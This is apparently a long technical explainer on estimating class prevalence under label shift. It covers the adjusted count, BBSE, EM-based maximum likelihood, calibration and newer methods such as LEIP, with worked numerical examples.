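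Quantification can also be used to calibrate a classifier and estimate its accuracy. The calibrated probability for a score of 0.7 is the estimated share of positives among all items with that score. Repeating this estimate for every score gives a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose accuracy can then be estimated as before.

If we can predict a classifier's accuracy on any group of items, we can also estimate prevalence and calibrate scores. Accuracy among items labelled positive is the share that are actually positive, and accuracy among items labelled negative is the share that are actually negative. In the running example at a prevalence of 10%, the classifier labels 180 items positive with 50% accuracy and 820 negative with 98.8% accuracy. The first group therefore contains 90 positives and the second contains 10, for a total of 100 out of 1,000. Once we can find the prevalence in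 any group, we can calibrate scores by finding the prevalence among items with the same score.

The proof takes the perfect method as given, so it does not assume label shift or any other kind of shift, and it doesn't explain how to obtain such a method. The step from quantification to calibration is especially demanding because most practical quantifiers use only the classifier's scores. Within a group of items with the same score, these contain no information about which class is more common.

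Moreo tested practical versions of the reductions that use ranges of scores instead of single values. For label shift, he used ten datasets and four types of classifier. He tested each combination on 100 samples of 250 items, with prevalences drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, and ranked the methods by their error on each sample, with 1 as the best.

| Task | Best method designed for the task | Best method from another task | Number of methods |
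|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 7.11 | 5.48 | 16 |
| Quantification | 4.09 | 6.10 | 13 |
| Accuracy prediction | 4.05 | 5.79 | 11 |

Under label shift, only calibration benefited from borrowing from other tasks, and the improvement did not come from the direct reductions. The two best methods were versions of EM, which estimates prevalence and corrects the probabilities together. Moreo counts EM as a quantification method, but Saerens and colleagues originally designed it to correct probabilities. A new method was close behind, with an average rank of 5.77. It estimates prevalence by matching score distributions, then calculates the share of positives in each range of scores.

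The worst calibration method, with an average rank of 11.71, adjusted every probability linearly, using a standard correction for estimating prevalence. This adjustment can get the average right and still give individual items the wrong probabilities, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, which changes the probabilities nonlinearly.

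## Can known error rates correct a count of predictions?

Anyone who knows how often a classifier errs on each class can remove the effect of those errors from the count. Under label shift, the share of target items that the classifier labels positive is tpr · q + fpr · (1 − q), and solving for q gives the adjusted count:

q̂ = (share − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

In the running example, the classifier has a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.1, and it labels 18% of items positive when the true prevalence is 10%. The adjusted count is (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.1, which is correct. The much worse classifier, with a tpr of 0.6 and an fpr of 0.4, labels 42% of the same items positive. Its adjusted count is (0.42 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.1, which is also correct.

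The formula works even for a classifier that is worse than guessing, as Forman noted, because the numerator and denominator are then usually both negative. It fails only if tpr equals fpr, because the classifier then labels the same share of items positive at every prevalence and its count contains no information about q.

### Measuring the error rates

The formula uses the classifier's error rates in the target data, which has no labels. Under label shift, the rates measured in the source data still apply, because the classifier computes its predictions from the features alone. Retraining the classifier or moving its cut-off changes the rates, so they have to be measured again.

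The error rates must be measured on labelled items that the classifier was not trained on, because it makes fewer errors on its own training data. Forman used cross-validation, splitting the training set into 50 parts, labelling each part with a classifier trained on the other 49, and pooling the errors.

Epidemiologists measure a medical test's error rates in a validation study, which compares the test with a more reliable one. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, require these rates to be "transportable" to the main study. They may not be if the test works better in some groups than in others. Suppose it detects 95% of infections in older people and 75% in younger people. If the infected people were mostly old in the validation study but are mostly young in the main study, overall sensitivity falls even though sensitivity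 within each age group is unchanged. In such cases, Edwards and colleagues use separate error rates for each group.

### One estimator, several discoveries

The correction comes from epidemiology. In *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966), Gart and Buck used it to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a screening test with known error rates. This was the second of two papers; in the first, they examined how measures of agreement between two tests relate to prevalence. Esuli and colleagues note that several later works wrongly credit the method to a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass, who had credited Gart and Buck.

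Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a correction, which epidemiologists now call the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Esuli and colleagues trace the correction's use for quantification in machine learning back to Vucetic and Obradovic in 2001. Saerens and colleagues called it the confusion matrix method in 2002, and Forman named it the adjusted count in 2005. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues derived a version for many classes, which they called black box shift estimation (BBSE). They learned of the earlier work only after submitting their paper. They acknowledged it in the published version, but pointed out that the earlier papers had not developed their theoretical guarantees or considered data with far more features than classes.

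### How precise is the estimate?

Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 225 pregnant women took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the uncorrected share.

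Rogan and Gladen's variance formula makes it possible to find the source of the extra uncertainty. With m target items, n₁ labelled positives and n₀ labelled negatives, the variance of q̂ is approximately

[share · (1 − share) / m + q̂² · tpr · (1 − tpr) / n₁ + (1 − q̂)² · fpr · (1 − fpr) / n₀] / (tpr − fpr)²

The three terms come from the count, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. In the HIV example, the third term makes up about 80% of the variance, because the false positive rate rests on 32 women. One more or one fewer false positive among them would have changed the result completely:

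| False positives among 32 uninfected women | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% |
| 1 (observed) | 2.4% |
| 2 | −1.0% |

Testing more women in the survey would hardly have helped. When the condition is rare, q̂² in the formula is tiny, so nearly all the error that the two estimated rates add to the prevalence estimate comes from fpr. When most items are positive, errors in tpr matter more.

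All three terms grow as tpr and fpr approach each other. With a tpr of 0.55 and an fpr of 0.45, the denominator of the adjusted count is 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in the count becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate. If the true prevalence is 10%, the target has 1,000 items and the error rates are known exactly, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for the classifier in the running example and 16 percentage points for this weak one. The weak classifier would need more than 100,000 items to match the other's standard error.

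Rare training classes cause a similar problem. If a classifier's tpr is 0.9, an estimate of it from ten positives has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. In Forman's text experiments, where 20% of the test set was positive, the adjusted count was not competitive when the training set had only ten positives. It underestimated the prevalence, and the error grew as he added training negatives. With more training positives, it converged to 20%.

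### Impossible estimates

The adjusted count lies between 0 and 1 only if the observed share lies between fpr and tpr. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, lists reasons why the observed share may fall outside that range: the shift may not be label shift, the measured error rates may be inaccurate, or the classifier's scores may be poor because it had too little training data. The share can also fall outside the range by chance. If a target sample contains no positives, the classifier labels a share fpr of it positive on average, so the estimate is negative about half the time even when the error rates are exactly right.

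The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces negative estimates with 0 and estimates above 1 with 1. With more than two classes, the results need rescaling to add up to 1. Esuli and colleagues consider clipping hard to justify and suggest softmax instead, which exponentiates each estimate and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. But softmax also changes estimates that were already between 0 and 1. With two classes, for example, it would turn a correct estimate of 10% into 31%.

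Clipping is easier to defend with two classes, because it selects the possible prevalence whose expected count is closest to the observed one. Its main danger is that it hides signs that the formula was misapplied. Clipping turns both −1% and −71% into 0%, although an estimate of −1% is probably noise and the −71% in the smoking example came from applying the formula to the wrong kind of shift.

### Choosing a better cut-off

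A classifier trained on few positives often labels almost everything negative. This may be the most accurate choice, but it makes both tpr and fpr small, so their difference is small too. Forman proposed moving the cut-off for counting, accepting what he called "worse classifier accuracy but better quantifier accuracy". One of his rules, Max, chooses the cut-off with the largest difference between tpr and fpr. Another, median sweep, computes the adjusted count at every cut-off and takes the median.

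Esuli and colleagues correctly object that there is no reason to expect the error rates at these cut-offs to be closer to the target's than those at other cut-offs. Under label shift, however, the rates carry over to the target at every cut-off, and the larger denominator at these cut-offs makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the rates.

Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, explains that when the scores are correct source probabilities, Max labels an item positive if its probability exceeds the training prevalence p, rather than 0.5. In his example, a single feature is normally distributed in each class, with means 0 and 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the training prevalence is 15%. With 1,000 target items and known error rates, the variance formula gives the following results for this example.

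| Cut-off | tpr | fpr | Standard error at q = 5% | Standard error at q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 2.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |

The lower cut-off reduces accuracy on the source population from 88% to 77%, but gives a clearly better estimate when half the target is positive. Its estimate is slightly worse when positives are rare, because the correction then has to subtract many more false positives. Tasche points out that Max maximises the denominator, which does not necessarily minimise the variance.

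### Using probabilities instead of labels

Bella and colleagues proposed a version in 2010 that uses the classifier's scores directly, now known as probabilistic adjusted count (PACC). It replaces the share of positive labels with the average score, and tpr and fpr with the average scores of the source positives and the source negatives:

q̂ = (average target score − average score of negatives) / (average score of positives − average score of negatives)

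Suppose the average score is 0.8 among positives and 0.2 among negatives. If the average in the target data is 0.26, the estimated prevalence is (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 10%. Probabilistic count, which uses the average score without adjustment, would give 26%.

According to Esuli and colleagues, Forman rejected PACC and probabilistic count for essentially the same reason, that the scores lose their calibration under dataset shift. The objection holds for probabilistic count but not for PACC, because under label shift the average score within each class stays the same, even if the scores were never calibrated. The formula works for any number computed from the features, as long as its average differs between the classes. The earlier flu calculation used the simplest such number, 1 for a cough and 0 for no cough.

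PACC uses more information than the labels provide, but it isn't always more precise than the adjusted count. In Tasche's bell-curve example, PACC was almost optimal when the target prevalence was near the training prevalence of 15%. When the target prevalence was above 80%, its variance was much larger than that of the adjusted count with a cut-off at p. Maximum likelihood had the lowest variance throughout because it uses the whole distribution of the feature rather than a single average.

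### More than two classes

With several classes, each kind of confusion has its own rate. Suppose a classifier labels patients as having flu, colds or allergies, and the three conditions were equally common in the source data. The middle columns show how it labels patients with each condition, and the last column shows how it labels patients in the target data.

| Label | Flu patients | Cold patients | Allergy patients | All target patients |
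|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 80% | 20% | 10% | 29% |
| Cold | 10% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Allergy | 10% | 10% | 80% | 31% |

Each row gives one equation. The first is 0.8 · q(flu) + 0.2 · q(cold) + 0.1 · q(allergy) = 0.29. The only solution to all three equations is 20% flu, 50% colds and 30% allergies.

Lipton and colleagues write the same system as

C · w = μ

Here C is the joint confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of all source items that belong to class j and receive label i. The vector μ contains the share of target items that receive each label. The unknown vector w contains the ratio of new to old prevalence for each class, w(y) = q(y) / p(y). In the example, w is 0.6 for flu, 1.5 for colds and 0.9 for allergies. Multiplying the old prevalences by these ratios gives the new ones, and Bayes' rule uses the same ratios to correct the old posteriors.

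BBSE assumes that the shift is label shift, that every class in the target occurs in the source, and that C is invertible, so no two sets of class proportions lead to the same predicted label frequencies. Researchers can check the third assumption on labelled source data, but not the first, because it also concerns the target.

Lipton and colleagues state that the confusion matrix is invertible if the classifier gives each label more often to its own class than to any other class. This is true for two or three classes but not always for four. Suppose the classes form two pairs, A with B and C with D. A classifier labels a third of each class correctly, gives a sixth the label of the other class in the pair, and splits the remaining half equally between the labels of the other pair. A target made up equally of A and B and a target made up equally of C and D then both receive each label a quarter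 of the time, so the matrix is not invertible. The matrix is always invertible if the classifier labels more than half of every class correctly.

The method can also fail when a class is rare in the source, because the classifier may never predict it. Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead of labels, as PACC does, or merging classes. After merging, the method can no longer estimate the prevalence of each merged class separately, but it can still give accurate estimates for the others.

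### The error bound

If the three assumptions hold, the BBSE estimates of w and q converge to the true values as the source and target samples grow, even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. The classifier can be anything that assigns labels, including a laboratory test or a language model.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error for finite samples. With n labelled source items, m target items and k classes, the following holds with high probability once n is large enough:

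‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

The left side is the squared error summed over all the weights, and c is a constant. The two terms in the second bracket come from estimating C on source data and μ on target data. Because these terms are added, collecting more unlabelled items cannot make up for a shortage of labelled ones, as in the HIV survey.

The factor ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, measures the size of the shift. Without shift, every weight is 1 and the sum is k, the number of classes. If a class grows from 1% to 50%, its weight is 50 and it adds 2,500 to the sum. The estimate then relies heavily on a class with few source examples. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal class proportions in the training set when the researcher can choose them and does not know the target proportions.

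The last factor, σ, is the smallest singular value of C. Lipton and colleagues write "eigenvalue" in the theorem, but their proof uses singular values. A change of length 1 in the weights w moves the label frequencies by at least σ, so an error in the frequencies can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ in the estimated weights. For the classifier in the running example, σ is 0.4. For the weak classifier with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, also trained on balanced classes, it is 0.05, which makes the bound on the squared error 64 times as large. If a classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is 0. Since σ can be estimated from source data, they suggest choosing the classifier with the largest value.

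The number of features affects the bound only through the quality of the classifier. But the bound is far too loose to serve as a margin of error. In the running example, with 10,000 source items, 10,000 target items and the constant of 80 from the proof, it allows an error of about 1.6 in a weight vector whose true values are 0.2 and 1.8. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for the estimated prevalence.

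### Experiments with images

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used half of the training data to train a small neural network and the other half to measure its confusion matrix. The digits were equally common in training, and the team drew the target proportions at random. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which reweights the source classes until their images resemble the target images. BBSE's error fell faster as the samples grew. Kernel mean matching also became too slow beyond about 8,000 items, because it inverts a matrix with one row and one column per item. On very small datasets, BBSE did worse than the baseline, since splitting the data left too little to train the network.

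The team then used the estimated weights to retrain the classifier, so that errors on classes that had become more common counted for more. They set negative weights to 0, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for making errors. Retraining improved predictions on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, they compared the retrained classifier only with one trained without weights, because the images were too many and too complex for the kernel method.

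In all these experiments, the team created the shift by resampling, so label shift held by design. The results show that BBSE can estimate a large change in class proportions from complex images, but they don't show how often real changes are label shifts. When prevalence has not changed, noisy weights can make a classifier worse. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only after a test has detected a shift, and later methods shrink the weights towards 1.

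### Testing whether prevalence has changed

Under the three BBSE assumptions, prevalence is unchanged if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels are unchanged. A test for shift therefore only needs to compare the classifier's outputs on held-out source items with its outputs on the target, using a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. This is much easier than comparing the images themselves, which have hundreds of dimensions.

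Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing, removing some of the 5s from the first two sets. When they removed none, the test gave false alarms at the intended rate. It detected the removal of half the 5s more reliably than a kernel test on the images did. It nearly matched an ideal test that used the true labels, and training the classifier further made the test more sensitive.

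The test can detect a change, but attributing that change to prevalence requires assuming label shift. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that usually predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays in 0.1% of patients, but predicts it in 5% in January. An outbreak could explain the rise, but if the clinic has also bought a new X-ray machine, the model may instead be making more false positives. The test would give the same result in either case.

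Two changes can also cancel out. Suppose prevalence in the running example falls from 50% to 10% while the false positive rate rises from 10% to 46%. The classifier still labels half of the items positive, so the test detects no change and the adjusted count remains at 50%.

A second classifier can sometimes help check whether label shift holds. Tasche notes that under label shift, every classifier whose tpr and fpr differ should lead to the same prevalence, apart from estimation error. If two of them disagree significantly, label shift may not hold.

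### Fisher consistency

Sampling error makes every estimator wrong on some datasets, so Tasche proposed judging estimators first on whole populations. An estimator is Fisher consistent for a family of target distributions if it gives the exact prevalence for each one when applied to the full distribution instead of a sample. He regards this as a minimum requirement. An estimator that doesn't meet it can remain wrong however much data it receives. Fisher consistent estimators may still be too noisy to use.

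The adjusted count is Fisher consistent under label shift because its formula is the equation solved for prevalence. Classify and count is right at only one prevalence, so it fails this requirement. So does CDE-Iterate, a method that counts positive labels, moves the cut-off to suit the estimated prevalence, and counts again until the result converges. In earlier experiments, it had seemed to do as well as the adjusted count or better. Tasche proved that it converges, but gave a counterexample in which it converges to the wrong prevalence even under label shift.

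Fisher consistency depends on the kind of shift. Tasche considered a slightly wider family in which the features of each class may change, as long as each feature value remains as many times more common in one class than in the other. Suppose that mild symptoms become more common among both ill and healthy people:

| | Strong symptoms | Mild symptoms | No symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people, source | 60% | 30% | 10% |
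| Healthy people, source | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Ill people, target | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Healthy people, target | 5% | 65% | 30% |

Strong symptoms are still six times as common among the ill, and mild symptoms equally common in both groups. A classifier that labels people as ill if they have strong symptoms had a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in the source. If half of the target population is ill, it labels 17.5% of people as ill, and the adjusted count is (0.175 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 15%. The EM method, which relies only on the ratios between the classes, gives the correct answer of 50%.

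## Can maximum likelihood recover the new prevalence?

Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct a classifier's probabilities, and the average of the corrected probabilities is the new prevalence. At first neither is available. Saerens and colleagues got around this in 2002 by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds. Their method needs the classifier's probabilities for the target items and the source prevalence p, but no error rates:

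1. Start with q̂ = p.
2. Correct each item's probability with Bayes' rule, as if q̂ were the true prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The result is the new q̂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q̂ stops changing.

This is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models when some data are missing, here the target labels. The method is also known as SLD, EMQ or MLLS. Tasche notes that Peters and Coberly already studied the same algorithm in 1976.

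Suppose the classifier in the running example gives a score of 0.9 to every item it labels positive and 0.1 to every other item. These scores are calibrated at the training prevalence of 50%. In the target, 18% of items score 0.9 and 82% score 0.1.

| Round | Prevalence assumed | Score of 0.9 becomes | Score of 0.1 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
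| 2 | 0.244 | 0.744 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.636 | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.577 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

The first round gives the probabilistic count, 24.4%. Later rounds converge to the true prevalence of 10%, which the adjusted count also gives.

Near the end, each round removes about 40% of the remaining error. Convergence is much slower when the classes are hard to tell apart. For the weak classifier with a tpr of 0.55 and an fpr of 0.45, the first round moves the estimate only from 50% to 49.6%, and getting close to 10% takes hundreds of rounds. Stopping early gives an estimate near the training prevalence. Tasche recommends solving for the limit directly when there are two classes.

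### What the method maximises

The likelihood of a prevalence q is the probability of the observed target features if q were true. Under label shift, its logarithm is

log L(q) = Σᵢ log [ (q / p) · s(xᵢ) + ((1 − q) / (1 − p)) · (1 − s(xᵢ)) ] + constant

where s(xᵢ) is the source probability that item i is positive. The square bracket is the ratio Q(xᵢ) / P(xᵢ), which compares how common such an item would be at prevalence q with how common it was in the source. The constant depends only on P(xᵢ), so nobody has to model the features themselves, even if they are images with thousands of pixels.

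For 1,000 items in the running example, this becomes

log L(q) = 180 · log(0.2 + 1.6q) + 820 · log(1.8 − 1.6q) + constant

Without its constant term, the log-likelihood is 0 at a prevalence of 50% and 187 at 24.4%, and it reaches its maximum of 222 at 10%. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the log-likelihood has no lower peak where EM could get stuck, which Saerens and colleagues had warned might happen. The expression inside each logarithm is linear in q, so its logarithm is concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. A concave function can have a flat top but not two separate peaks. The same argument works for any number of classes, and it means researchers can use any standard convex optimiser instead of EM. EM's starting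 guess must give every class a share above zero, because the correction multiplies by that share and a class that starts at zero stays there.

The guarantee depends on knowing the source probabilities of every class. It no longer holds when the target contains a class that the source lacks, a problem called open-set label shift. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) uses an EM algorithm for this harder problem, but proves only that the algorithm reaches a local maximum, and recommends trying several starting values.

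Since the likelihood is defined only for prevalences between 0 and 1, EM cannot return an estimate outside that range. If only 8% of items in the running example scored 0.9, the adjusted count would be −2.5% and the likelihood would be highest at 0. Clipping the adjusted count also gives 0, and with either method, a reader who sees only the final estimate misses the warning sign of a negative value.

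The likelihood also provides a test of whether prevalence has changed. If it has not, twice the gain in log-likelihood between p and q̂ approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one. In the running example, twice the gain is about 443, and a value above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. Saerens and colleagues applied the test in their experiment with artificial data. It was significant in all ten runs at every prevalence except the training prevalence of 50%, where it was significant in none.

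In the same experiment, EM came closer to the truth than the adjusted count. When the true prevalence was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the adjusted count 18.1%. But the comparison is unfair to the adjusted count, because the team measured the error rates on the network's own training data, where it would have made fewer errors than on new data. An uncorrected count from a classifier that is right on 90% of each class would also be about 18%, which suggests that the adjustment hardly corrected anything.

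### When the scores are not calibrated

The adjusted count works with any scores, because it measures how the classifier behaves on each class. EM instead treats the scores as correct probabilities. Garg and colleagues illustrate the danger with a single feature that follows a bell curve in each class. The two curves have equal width and opposite means, and the classes are equally common in the source. A classifier uses only the sign of the feature and assigns probability c to the likelier class. If the means are 1.28 and −1.28, the classifier is right on 90% of each class, as in the running example, so the calibrated value of c is 0.9.

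If the true prevalence is 10% and the classifier uses another value of c, EM goes wrong even with unlimited data:

| Value of c | EM estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 4.3% |
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 10% |
| 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 17.3% |

An overconfident classifier leaves too little for EM to correct. As c approaches 1, the estimate approaches 18%, the result of classify and count. An underconfident classifier causes EM to correct too much. Unless the estimate hits 0 or 1, the error in the prevalence is

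|1 − 2q| · |r − c| / |2c − 1|

where r is the calibrated value. It grows with both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. Since the denominator is smaller for underconfident scores, they do more damage. Iqbal and colleagues saw this in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, although even the distorted ones led EM far closer to the target prevalence than making no correction.

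Garg and colleagues proved that EM converges to the true prevalence as the target sample grows if two conditions hold. The first is canonical calibration, which means that among source items given the same list of class probabilities, the share of each class matches its probability in the list. With more than two classes, calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. The second is that the confusion matrix built from the probabilities is invertible, which BBSE also requires.

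The classifier does not have to output the true posterior P(Y ∣ X) for EM to recover the prevalence. The two-score classifier above uses little of the feature beyond its sign, and EM still finds the right prevalence when c is 0.9.

### Calibrating a neural network for EM

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so EM was at a disadvantage with their raw outputs. Alexandari and colleagues recalibrated the networks on held-out source data before running EM. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) divides a network's raw outputs zₖ by a single number T, as ordinary temperature scaling does, and also adds a constant bₖ for each class k:

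P(Y = k ∣ x) = exp(zₖ / T + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T + bⱼ)

An optimiser finds the T and constants that make the held-out labels most probable. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier instead of a shared T.

The constants matter because a network can have about the right confidence overall and still give one class too much probability and another too little. Temperature scaling cannot remove this bias. With the constants, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out data.

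Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with RLLS, a version of BBSE that shrinks the estimated weights towards 1. They used ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 and drew target proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. At α = 0.1, a few classes usually make up most of the target. With 8,000 held-out and 8,000 target images, the median squared errors of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, were:

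| Calibration | EM | RLLS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.90 |
| BCTS | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 0.91 |

Calibration hardly affected RLLS but reduced EM's error by a factor of 36. When the target proportions were nearly equal (α = 10), the two methods performed about equally well after calibration. On retinal photographs, some showing diabetic damage, EM beat RLLS even with raw scores when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%.

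The team also used EM's estimates to correct the networks' predictions. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, this raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points with raw scores and 5.75 with BCTS. On the retinal images, with healthy eyes at 50% and 1,500 images for calibration, the gains were 2.2 and 4.6 points. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, they were 14 and 24 points. But EM with BCTS also added 21 points on CIFAR-100 at α = 10, when prevalence had changed little, so most of the 24-point gain probably did not come from correcting the shift.

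These networks are several years old, and newer classifiers may be better or worse calibrated, but EM's accuracy still depends on calibration, including the bias of each class.

### Which source prevalence to use

If the scores are biased, the choice of p matters too. Suppose half the source items are positive but the average score is 0.6. On target data with no shift, EM with p = 0.5 estimates 0.6 in the first round and then moves further from the true 0.5. Alexandari and colleagues proved that EM stays where it started on unshifted data only if p is the average score, here 0.6. The ratio q̂ / p is then 1, which correctly shows no change. The prevalence estimate should come from applying this ratio to the true source prevalence, because the q̂ of 0.6 still contains the bias.

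On the retina data with temperature scaling, setting p to the share of labels lowered accuracy by 65 points when half of the eyes were healthy and by 92 points when 90% were. Setting p to the average score raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After BCTS, the choice of p made no difference because BCTS makes the two values equal.

Using the average score prevents EM from estimating a shift when there is none, but Iqbal and colleagues point out that this does not make EM consistent. Scores can have the right average and still be wrong for individual items. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), which pairs EM with vector scaling, likewise warns that poor calibration can degrade the estimates.

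### What the confusion matrix leaves out

Garg and colleagues also asked why EM does better than BBSE after calibration. They showed that both methods reduce each item to a summary, then look for the class proportions that best reproduce the distribution of that summary in the target. BBSE summarises each item by its predicted label and finds the proportions by solving linear equations. EM summarises it by the full list of probabilities and maximises the likelihood.

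The confusion matrix can also be used to calibrate scores. If 90% of the source items that the classifier labels positive are truly positive, then a score of 0.9 for each of them is calibrated. This let Garg and colleagues separate the effect of maximising the likelihood from the effect of using finer scores. With these coarse scores, maximum likelihood did about as well as BBSE on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With finer scores calibrated by BCTS on the image data, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores rather than from maximising the likelihood.

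To see how the detail helps, suppose the classifier in the running example distinguishes strong cases from weak ones:

| Calibrated score | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 70% | 2% |
| 0.71 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.29 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 70% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the tpr is still 0.9 and the fpr 0.1. Scores of 0.97 and 0.71 both get a positive label, although a score of 0.97 is 35 times as common among positives as among negatives, and a score of 0.71 only 2.5 times. At a prevalence of 10%, with 1,000 target items and known class distributions, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points using labels and 1.3 using all four scores. Using the scores lowers the variance by about 30%, a smaller gain than in the experiments.

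Garg and colleagues bound EM's error by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of target items. The second is proportional to the calibration error, which more target data cannot reduce. Both are divided by a measure of how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak, so the bound is looser when coarser scores flatten the peak. In artificial data with known posteriors, dividing the scores into more bins made the peak sharper and the estimates more accurate. With a limited source sample, though, too many bins can lead to overfitting and make calibration worse.

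### Counting labels instead of averaging probabilities

CDE-Iterate (Xue and Weiss, 2009) works like EM, but in each round it counts the items whose corrected probability is above 0.5 instead of averaging the probabilities. An item with a 40% chance of being positive adds 0.4 to EM's total and nothing to CDE-Iterate's.

This breaks the method, because the true prevalence is the average of the correct posteriors and not the share of them above 0.5. In Tasche's counterexample, a feature follows bell curves with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, and the training prevalence is 50%. With the full distributions and no sampling error, the methods give:

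| True prevalence | CDE-Iterate, first count | Second count | Limit | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.3% | 7.2% | 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 23.9% | 30% |

The first count is too high and the limit is too low, so the estimates pass close to the truth on the way. This could explain why CDE-Iterate did well in earlier experiments. In the running example it would get stuck at 18%, because at that prevalence a score of 0.9 becomes 0.66, so every label stays the same.

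*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, which also counts labels. LEIP first accepts the classifier's labels for the items it is most confident about. The share of items accepted equals the classifier's lowest true positive rate for any class. LEIP then goes through the remaining items in decreasing order of confidence. It corrects each item's probabilities using the class proportions among the items labelled so far, gives the item its most probable label and updates the proportions. Finally, it uses the resulting proportions to correct the probabilities for all items, and counts the resulting labels.

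Zhang and colleagues argue that LEIP needs weaker calibration than EM, because only the most probable label after correction has to be right. They tested it with 50 random target distributions per setting. The mean squared errors of the weights on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 held-out images, multiplied by 1,000, include:

| Shift | Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (α = 0.1) | None | 2.60 | 10.4 | 9.41 |
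| Severe (α = 0.1) | BCTS | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.39 |
| Severe (α = 0.1) | Vector scaling | 2.81 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Mild (α = 10) | BCTS | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Mild (α = 10) | Vector scaling | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

LEIP beat EM in most settings, but EM was usually slightly better on MNIST with raw or temperature-scaled scores. On CIFAR-10 with BCTS and a severe shift, EM and RLLS were about equally accurate with 4,000 held-out images, but EM was clearly better with 1,000 or 2,500.

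LEIP has the same weakness as CDE-Iterate because it also counts labels. In the running example, the classifier is equally confident about every item, so LEIP accepts every label and finds 18% positives, then 18% again in the final pass. This happens even though the scores are perfectly calibrated, and more data would not help. Zhang and colleagues assume that the classifier's confident predictions are almost always right, in which case counting and averaging differ on few items. LEIP may therefore be a good choice for an accurate image classifier, but it is risky when the classes overlap heavily.

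The teams also disagree about how to estimate the source prevalence. Zhang and colleagues found that with uncalibrated scores, both EM and LEIP gave better weights when they divided the estimates by each class's share of the labels instead of its average score. The label shares may have done less harm in their datasets because the classes are roughly equal in size, whereas some grades of retinal disease are rare.

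### Adding a prior and updating item by item

With many classes, some have so few target items that their estimated shares are very noisy. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adds a Dirichlet prior to EM, which works like adding imaginary items to each class before calculating the shares. If the prior adds ten items to each of two classes and EM's corrected probabilities sum to 100 positives among 1,000 items, the next estimate is 110 / 1,020, or 10.8%. Hu and Barria adjust each class's prior parameter during estimation, whereas an earlier method used the same parameter for every class.

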